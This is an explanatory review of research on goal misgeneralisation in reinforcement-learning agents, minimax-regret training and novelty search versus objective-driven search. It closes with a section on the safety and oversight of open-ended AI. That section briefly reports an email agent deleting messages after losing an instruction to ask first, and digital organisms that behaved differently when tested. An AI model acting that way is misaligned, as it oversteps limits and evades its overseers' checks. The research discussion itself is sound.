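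Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent collected apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. When they let it run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

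In another of their worlds, the agent earned reward for chopping down trees and kept learning throughout. Trees grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement brought more reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" were equally good goals. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree in most copies of the world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers prevented trees from growing back after the last one was gone, the agent cut them all down and could not recover. Continued learning can therefore correct a wrong goal, but only if the agent's mistakes don't destroy what it needs to keep learning.

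### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask which training objectives allow this kind of mistake. They compare a true goal $R$ with a proxy goal $\tilde R$, such as "bananas in the basket" and "yellow things in the basket". A level does not separate the goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

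$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under goal $R$. A level separates the true goal from the proxy by $C$ if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best true return. A table with a lemon on it can separate the goal of sorting bananas from the proxy of sorting yellow things, but a table with only bananas cannot, since an arm that sorts yellow things perfectly also sorts bananas perfectly there.

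Let $\alpha$ be the share of separating levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment, when people use the agent. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. Real training never finds a perfect policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training may stop at any policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best one. They scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1.

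Theorem 1 is about ordinary training, which maximises expected return over a fixed mix of levels. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training could accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and whose true return there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

Theorem 2 is about minimax regret, in which an adversary picks the mix of levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. Write $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the policy's average shortfall on a mix of levels $\Lambda$. If the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable worst case, then

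$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \le \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda) \le \varepsilon$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the deployment mix is one the adversary could have picked. The right-hand one holds because the theorem assumes the policy can observe which level it is in. Such a policy could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst case is zero.

Suppose 2% of training levels and 95% of deployment levels separate the goals, the tolerance is 0.05, and a policy that pursues the proxy loses more than 0.8 on every separating level. It loses nothing on the others. Its average losses are then:

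| | Share of separating levels | Loss from pursuing the proxy | Largest loss under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2% | Between 0.016 and 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Deployment | 95% | More than 0.76 | 0.05 |

Ordinary training could accept this policy because a loss of 0.02 is within the tolerance. In deployment, the same policy loses more than three-quarters of the largest possible return. Minimax regret rules it out because the adversary would choose only separating levels, where the policy's loss is over 0.8. Any policy that minimax regret accepts loses at most 0.05 in deployment.

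The example also suggests why a few extra levels can help so much. If separating levels made up 6.25% of training, a policy that lost more than 0.8 on each of them would lose more than 0.05 overall, and ordinary training would have to reject it too. With minimax regret, the adversary can choose these levels however rare they are in the original mix. It looks for large losses whatever their cause, so nobody needs to know what the proxy is.

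Theorem 1 shows only that ordinary training may produce the wrong goal. Whether it does so depends on what the network and the algorithm learn most easily, which the theorem doesn't cover. Theorem 2 gives a guarantee, but for an ideal version of training. The bound gets worse in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of perfect, and if the policy can't fully observe the level, the bound has to include losses that no policy could avoid.

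### What real algorithms achieved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical algorithms in three kinds of grid maze, in which a simulated mouse had to collect cheese or open chests:

| Maze | Typical training level | Separating level |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart |
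| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

The experiments varied the share of separating levels in the original mix from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents only on separating levels. Domain randomisation, which trains on the mix as it is, needed about 10% to teach the intended goal in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. With fewer separating levels, the mouse navigated well but headed for the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

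They compared this with Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL, which choose levels by regret. Both usually found the rare separating levels and replayed them far more often than they appeared in the original mix. In the corner maze, when 1% of the levels were separating, every regret-based version learned to go to the cheese, while domain randomisation failed.

Each method ran with two measures of regret. One was an estimate, the highest return so far on a level minus the agent's current average. The other used a program that solved each maze and calculated the best possible return exactly, though a real designer would seldom have such a program. With the exact measure, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three mazes at every share above zero, including 0.001%.

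The methods did worse with estimated regret, and in the chest maze ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The estimate can't reveal a shortfall on a level until the agent has done well there at least once. For example, if the best possible return on a maze is 1 but the agent has never scored more than 0.2 and still scores 0.2, the estimated regret is zero, while the true regret is 0.8. This happened in mazes with few chests, because the agent rarely opened many chests by luck. ACCEL then filled its collection with the wrong levels, and probably made the problem worse by creating variations of them.

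Both methods also depend on encountering separating levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one, so ACCEL could not find any if the mix had none. When the researchers allowed edits that could create separating levels, such as moving the cheese, ACCEL could learn the intended goal even from a mix without them.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

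The approach assumes that the agent can train on separating levels once the adversary has found them. If the arm's simulator has no lemons, the adversary cannot put one on the table. Designers can make the simulator produce more variety, but Shah and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate every kind, because many things stay constant during training without anyone noticing.

It also assumes that the reward is correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such rare cases. A designer who never thought about lemons may have written a reward that counts them as bananas, and the adversary would then find no loss when an arm sorts yellow things. The learned judges that accept failed robot attempts make this assumption harder to satisfy. Because the adversary looks for the largest apparent losses, it may also pick levels where a judge wrongly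 rejects good behaviour.

Some proposals try to avoid the need for rewarded training on levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. An agent called ACE kept learning on *CoinRun* levels where the coin had been moved, but received no reward information there. In at least one situation where a standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level, ACE went back for the coin. This method still requires access to the new levels before the agent has to act in them unsupervised.

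Shah and colleagues suggest training several policies, or otherwise tracking every goal that fits the training data, and asking a person when the policies or goals disagree. An arm that did this could ask about the lemon instead of guessing. But it may ask about nearly everything if it acts only when all its policies agree, and it won't ask at all if they have all learned to go by colour.

### Earlier goals that persist

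The experiments so far mostly trained an agent on one goal. An open-ended learner moves from goal to goal, so its behaviour in a new situation may depend on everything it practised before. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests this in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each training maze contained a goal object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

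Brown and Young's main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve trained on a single goal each, one for each combination of colour and shape. The other 96 started as copies of these and then trained on another goal. Each stage of training lasted three million steps. Brown and Young then gave every agent a choice between two objects. Adding a new colour and two new shapes gave 24 possible objects and 276 pairs, and each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes.

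Training gave an agent no guidance on choosing between two objects, so its choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of the agent choosing object A over object B depended only on the difference between their scores. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses crosses over diamonds 73% of the time and diamonds over rings 73% of the time should choose crosses over rings 88% of the time. They worked out the scores from three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predicted favourite was correct 89.73% of the time, averaged over a larger set of nearly 300 agents that included some trained with distracting objects.

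This figure shows that the agents' preferences were consistent. The scores came from watching the same agent make other choices, so they don't show that anyone could have predicted its preferences before the test.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, as earlier research on this type of image network would suggest, but the balance depended on the object used in training. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

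Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to pursue crosses but kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds, even though its later training never rewarded it for reaching either. SelMo's robots, by contrast, lost skills as new behaviour overwrote them. The maze agents kept needing the same skill, navigation, and had no reason to avoid the old object in later mazes.

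When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already reach the new object by heading for red, so training put little pressure on it to learn the shape. The order of the goals changed the result when they shared a feature, but made no clear difference when they had nothing in common.

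If a fruit-sorting arm behaves in the same way, training it to sort bananas and then another yellow fruit could strengthen its habit of sorting by colour. This would not show up in its success rate on either task.

### Forecasting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers $w$, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

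$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns each feature and how learning one affects others. The predicted chance that the agent goes for the object, when it is the only one in the maze, is $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

Simulated training raises the value of the goal object towards a fixed level $1/\tau$. If it runs until it gets there, the numbers change to

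$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi$$

The fraction measures how far the object's current value is from the target, and $S^\top\phi$ determines how the change is divided among the features.

A simplified version explains most of what the agents did. Let all features be equally easy to learn and independent of one another, start every value at 0, and set the target to 2. Training on a red diamond raises "red" and "diamond" to 1 each. A red cross is now worth 1 because it is red, so training on it has to add only 1 more, which it splits between "red" and "cross":

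| Feature | After the red diamond | After the red diamond, then the red cross | After the red cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The later training doesn't change the value of "diamond", but it strengthens "red" and gives "cross" half the value it would have had without the earlier goal. If the agent starts with a blue diamond instead, the red cross is worth nothing to it at first, so "red" and "cross" both rise to 1 while "blue" and "diamond" stay at 1.

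The full model has 57 adjustable settings, which all the agents share. Brown and Young fitted them to part of the data and measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices. Lower numbers are better:

| Prediction method | Training histories left out of the fit | Two-goal agents, after fitting to one-goal agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
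| Same model, ignoring the order of goals | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model could predict the effect of training on two goals using data only from agents trained on one. Its predictions were clearly worse when it was given only the last goal, so earlier training does matter. Including the order of the goals improved predictions little on average, which fits the finding that order mattered only when the goals shared a feature.

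The model correctly identified the agent's favourite object in 87.71% of pairs when episodes in which the agent reached neither object were included, and in 79.03% when they were excluded. These figures are for the agents the model was fitted to, so they are not forecasts for new agents. The model also left a good deal unexplained, since scores fitted separately to each agent's choices had an error of only 0.092.

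### What mazes can and cannot show

Small worlds are well suited to proving that something can happen. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a correct reward and skilful behaviour guarantee the right goal, and CoinRun is one. Mazes also allow measurements that would be impossible in a real kitchen. Researchers know the true goal and can count the levels that distinguish it from other goals, compute regret exactly, and train hundreds of agents that differ only in their training history.

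These examples are a poor guide to how often agents pursue the wrong goal in practice. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of them to show the problem. The agent that followed a misleading partner is stronger evidence, because other researchers had built it for another purpose, but it is a single case in a simulator.

The numbers are unlikely to carry over to richer agents either. Even in simple games, ordinary training needed anywhere from about 1% to 10% separating levels. Brown and Young used one network design, one learning algorithm and one training run for each history, with at most two goals in a row. Their objects had exactly two features, both known in advance, and in the model an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Nobody has such a list of features for a kitchen, and a quality like "ripe enough to eat today" may not be a sum of feature values.

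A robot built on a foundation model may already distinguish lemons from bananas, which could make the intended goal easier to learn. But it has also gone through far more than two stages of training, and these experiments can't show which of its earlier habits would persist. AdA's apparent preference for black cubes, or for whatever was on its left, suggests that larger agents pick up such habits too, though nobody traced this preference to its cause.

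Shah and colleagues propose measuring the problem by varying, in tests, features that never changed in training and recording what fraction of the changes lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal. For the fruit-sorting arm, this would mean changing the colour of the basket, the side of the table it stands on or the kind of fruit beside the bananas, and counting how often the arm still sorts skilfully but by the wrong rule.

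## Does directing an open-ended search stop it from discovering anything?

Keeping an agent to its intended goal is useful only if setting that goal was a good idea. Some researchers argue that setting a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. Suppose a banana lies behind a pane of glass, and a robot arm earns more reward the closer its gripper gets to the fruit. Training will teach the arm to press its gripper against the glass. To reach the banana, the arm has to move away from it and around the pane, but moving away lowers its reward.

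*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls a problem deceptive when a search that follows the score is unlikely to find the solution in a reasonable time. In such a problem, the score does not reward the stepping stones, the intermediate behaviours that lead to the solution.

### Searching for novelty in a maze

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is

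$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries. They tested this on a simulated robot in a maze and described its behaviour only by where it finished. Suppose one robot finishes in a dead end 10 units from the goal, where dozens have finished before, and another finishes 60 units away in an empty corridor. A search for closeness favours the robot in the dead end, while novelty search favours the one in the corridor, which may be the way through.

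An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copied the neural networks of the highest-scoring robots with small changes. It had up to 250,000 attempts to solve each maze. The number of successful runs out of 40 was:

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 | 4 |

In the hard maze, the search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded three times according to one part of the paper and four times according to another. Either way, it did no better than chance. In the medium maze, both this search and novelty search always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many attempts.

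Lehman and Stanley also evolved a simulated two-legged robot. At first, novelty search rewarded it for falling over in new ways. Once it had tried the simple ways of falling, it had to stay up longer to do anything new. Over 50 runs, robots evolved for novelty walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots evolved to walk far.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, also by Lehman and Stanley, makes the strongest version of the case by arguing that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is as a guide to reaching it. If so, steering is least effective for ambitious goals, which are the ones people most need help to reach.

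### Images that a search could not find twice

The best-known evidence for this claim comes from *Picbreeder*, in which Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe a website where people evolved images and built on images that others had published. A small neural network drew each image. The user picked favourites from a set of 15, and the program produced 15 more by changing the networks that drew those favourites. The site as a whole had no target, but its users found recognisable butterflies, cars and a skull.

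Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six of these images and set them as targets for the same algorithm. It now had 150 candidates per generation, up to 30,000 generations and a score for resemblance to the target. They ran it 20 times for each image:

| Target | Successful runs | Average generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder |
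|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp (an abstract pattern) | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A search for skulls would have discarded these images, and Woolley and Stanley point out that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made it even more likely to do so. Even when searches for a target image succeeded, they produced larger networks than the originals because they had matched the target piece by piece. For the two simplest images, these networks averaged 23 and 26 connections, compared with 5 and 7 on Picbreeder.

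However, the comparison relies on hindsight. The 74 generations cover only the skull's own line of descent, not the thousands of other images that people evolved on the site. Picbreeder produced the skull once, and Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve it again from scratch. They argue for judging a search by the range of interesting things it finds. That standard may suit an art website, but it doesn't suit someone who needs a robot to do a specific task, such as opening a drawer.

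People also directed the search in Picbreeder, by choosing the parents of every generation. The evidence therefore counts against fixing a distant target in advance, but not against guiding a search one step at a time.

### The human choices inside novelty

Novelty search has its own weakness in large spaces. Much of its success in the hard maze depended on the outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could earn novelty by wandering off in new directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for a search that rewarded closeness to the goal, a difference too small to rule out chance.

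The choice to describe each robot by its final position also mattered. When Lehman and Stanley described it only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places counted as the same. The amount of detail mattered much less. Novelty search still worked when they recorded the robot's position 200 times per attempt, and when they divided the maze into just four squares. The description had to keep the stepping stones to the goal distinct, and Lehman and Stanley say that people must fit it to the problem.

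In novelty search, people influence what the search finds by choosing which behaviour to measure, even if they don't set a goal. Measuring where a robot ends up, for example, treats location as more important than energy use. Novelty search therefore can't show what a search would discover without human influence.

### From unpredictability to danger

If people can influence an open-ended search only indirectly, they may not be able to keep it safe. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish the designers' ideal objective, which includes avoiding harm, from the explicit incentives they build into the system, such as a reward for novelty. The resulting agents may learn to pursue something different from both. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of what the designers want, but in open-ended search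 it is often a guess about what will lead to good results.

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control and care about justice. They consider much of this divergence good, an unusual position. Strict control of what agents pursue might also prevent improvements that nobody thought to ask for.

Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether people can control open-ended systems without losing their creativity. They give biological examples on both sides. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, working with a closed population in which they could choose among the animals. Cane toads released in Australia couldn't be recalled, and they caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were brought in to solve.

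Hughes and colleagues call directing an open-ended system an open problem, because such systems often have no clear objective to adjust and are less predictable by design. They want direction for usefulness as well as safety, since a system without it may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They add that a good system would have to bring unexpected and important discoveries to people's attention, which it could not do by only following a list of requests.

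Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the strongest safety claim, that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which an observer who stops learning at time $t$ will always face later artifacts that are harder to predict. Let $R_t(A)$ be the expected harm from artifact $A$, judged by what the observer knows at time $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most harm people will accept. A safety check made at time $t$ fails to hold if the artifact at some later time $u$ stays within this limit but the one at a still later time $v$ exceeds it:

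$$R_t(A_u) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_v)$$

This describes a real danger, but it does not follow from the definition of open-endedness, because unpredictable results are not necessarily harmful. The fruit-sorting arm might build towers that nobody could predict, but if it had weak motors and was bolted to its table, it could still be unable to hurt anyone. Sheth and colleagues similarly accept that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a related formula for alignment with human values.

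The definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. The argument therefore supports repeated checks more than it supports the idea that oversight is hopeless, and Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation. The argument also assumes endless novelty, which current embodied agents do not produce. Even AdA's behaviour eventually showed little novelty.

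One example from practice is an email agent that deleted messages after losing an instruction to ask first. The case shows that a long-running agent can lose a constraint, which is a good reason to test agents before giving them access to anything valuable. But it doesn't show what an open-ended search will do, because the agent was pursuing an assigned task.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They support this with OpenClaw, an agent platform whose registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. These figures are consistent with a trade-off, but nobody varied speed or novelty to measure the effect on safety.

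### Running the search again

Sheth and colleagues argue that small changes early in an open-ended run can have large effects later, so people may be unable to reproduce a result or work out what caused it. This concern about traceability is easier to test. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed measuring these effects by running a search for a while, copying its state and letting the copies continue separately.

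*Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) explains how to find what made a discovery likely. Suppose only one of 50 runs produces a robot that can open a drawer. Researchers restart that run many times from each of several saved points, using different random numbers each time. If 2% of restarts from generation 300 succeed and 80% of those from generation 450 do, something that happened between those generations made the discovery likely. Researchers can then restart the run from points between them to narrow down the cause.

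Biologists first used this method on bacteria, and found that a series of earlier mutations had made a rare ability, feeding on citrate, more likely to evolve. Ferguson and Lalejini applied it to evolving computer programs and found that a population's chance of eventually solving its problem could rise without a matching rise in its score. This supports the argument about deception, although the programs evolved to solve a fixed problem rather than in an open-ended search.

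Many simulations can repeat a run exactly if researchers reuse the same random numbers, so the traceability problem is less severe in simulation than Sheth and colleagues suggest. Researchers can't return a physical robot's motors and surroundings to exactly the same state. Even in simulation, replays can take a lot of computation. Restarting Enhanced POET 20 times from each of ten points would mean 200 more runs, and a single run takes days on heavy computing hardware.

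### Setting a target

A target can work well when progress towards it is easy to measure, as in the medium maze. It can also work on a deceptive problem if the search method is different. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that later researchers did better at reproducing Picbreeder images by adding a search for diverse solutions. Gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce its error, worked well on networks with a fixed structure. The failures in the 2011 experiment therefore came from combining a target with one search method.

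Reaching the target may still make later discoveries harder. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a web page by Earle and colleagues, shows the effect of changing single weights in networks that generate a skull image. In the network that people evolved, these changes could open the mouth or wink an eye, whereas in the one trained by gradient descent they destroyed the skull. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that open-ended search favours results that are easy to adapt in this way. The skulls illustrate the problem, but a few networks can't show how often reaching a target causes it.

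The evidence from embodied agents is more direct. The joystick robot that practised only with the ball never learned to use the joysticks it needed, and walkers trained directly on POET's hardest terrains stopped at the obstacles.

### Limiting the search

Another approach is to forbid some behaviour and leave the rest of the search free. The maze experiments show that such limits can increase useful discovery, because the walls kept robots out of an empty area where novelty was worthless. But people had to know the area was worthless.

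Forbidding a behaviour hinders discovery when later behaviours build on it. A rule against falling would have ruled out the two-legged robot's first discoveries. Guided skill discovery had a similar drawback in the Ant task with four holes, where the safer skills covered less of the safe ground.

Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know is safe, or limiting how much more complex each new artifact can be. They don't measure how much either limit would reduce what the search discovers. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test that could help measure this, in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is stricter than discarding dangerous behaviours afterwards, which matters for physical robots because they can do damage the first time they try something.

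*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) measures the effect of a limit in another way. It copies the state of a simulated world and puts a temporary wall in some of the copies. It then measures how far the walled and free copies diverge, and subtracts how far free copies diverge from one another by chance. This isolates the wall's effect on what happens later, but doesn't measure whether the outcome is better or safer.

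### Selecting from what the search produces

People can also let a search run on its own and choose what to keep. Choosing only at the end doesn't limit what the search can discover, but choices that determine what it builds on, as on Picbreeder, steer it.

Earle and colleagues measured the effects of such steering by replacing Picbreeder's users with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5. The model chose which images to breed and publish, without a target. They scored each archive on how well its images matched 1,824 names of objects, how varied the images looked and how varied their captions were. The averages from six runs of each version, with the human archive for comparison, were:

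| Who chose the images | Match to object names | Visual variety | Caption variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with 25% of actions random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model with a memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model given 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

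The model's selections made the images more recognisable than random choice did, without reducing their variety. This is the clearest measured evidence here that some direction need not reduce discovery. Earle and colleagues report that adding random actions increased variety but reduced quality. The score for matching object names barely changed when up to 25% of actions were random, but it was 0.085 or lower when at least half were.

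Selection could also narrow the search badly. In one run with a ten-step memory, every top-rated image was the lid of a drinks can, and each had a perfect score. The search had settled on one idea even without a target. A model of what people find interesting, like the one in OMNI, could narrow a robot's practice in the same way.

The scores were fairly repeatable. Visual variety differed by up to 0.15 between versions of the system, while the reported variation among runs of the same version was at most 0.021. People may therefore be able to predict how varied an archive will be without knowing which images it will contain. But the measures missed some problems. The archive from the version with 1,000 personalities had more varied captions than the human archive, but it contained many noisy patterns that a person could not recognise.

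Images can't cause physical damage, so these results are weak evidence about whether selection keeps a robot safe. Isolation prevents harm during the search only if nothing escapes, and the selected behaviour must eventually be used outside it. Ofria's digital organisms had already evolved to behave differently in the environment where he tested them. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest an easy first check for POET's walkers: moving them into a second simulator with different physics before anyone builds a robot.
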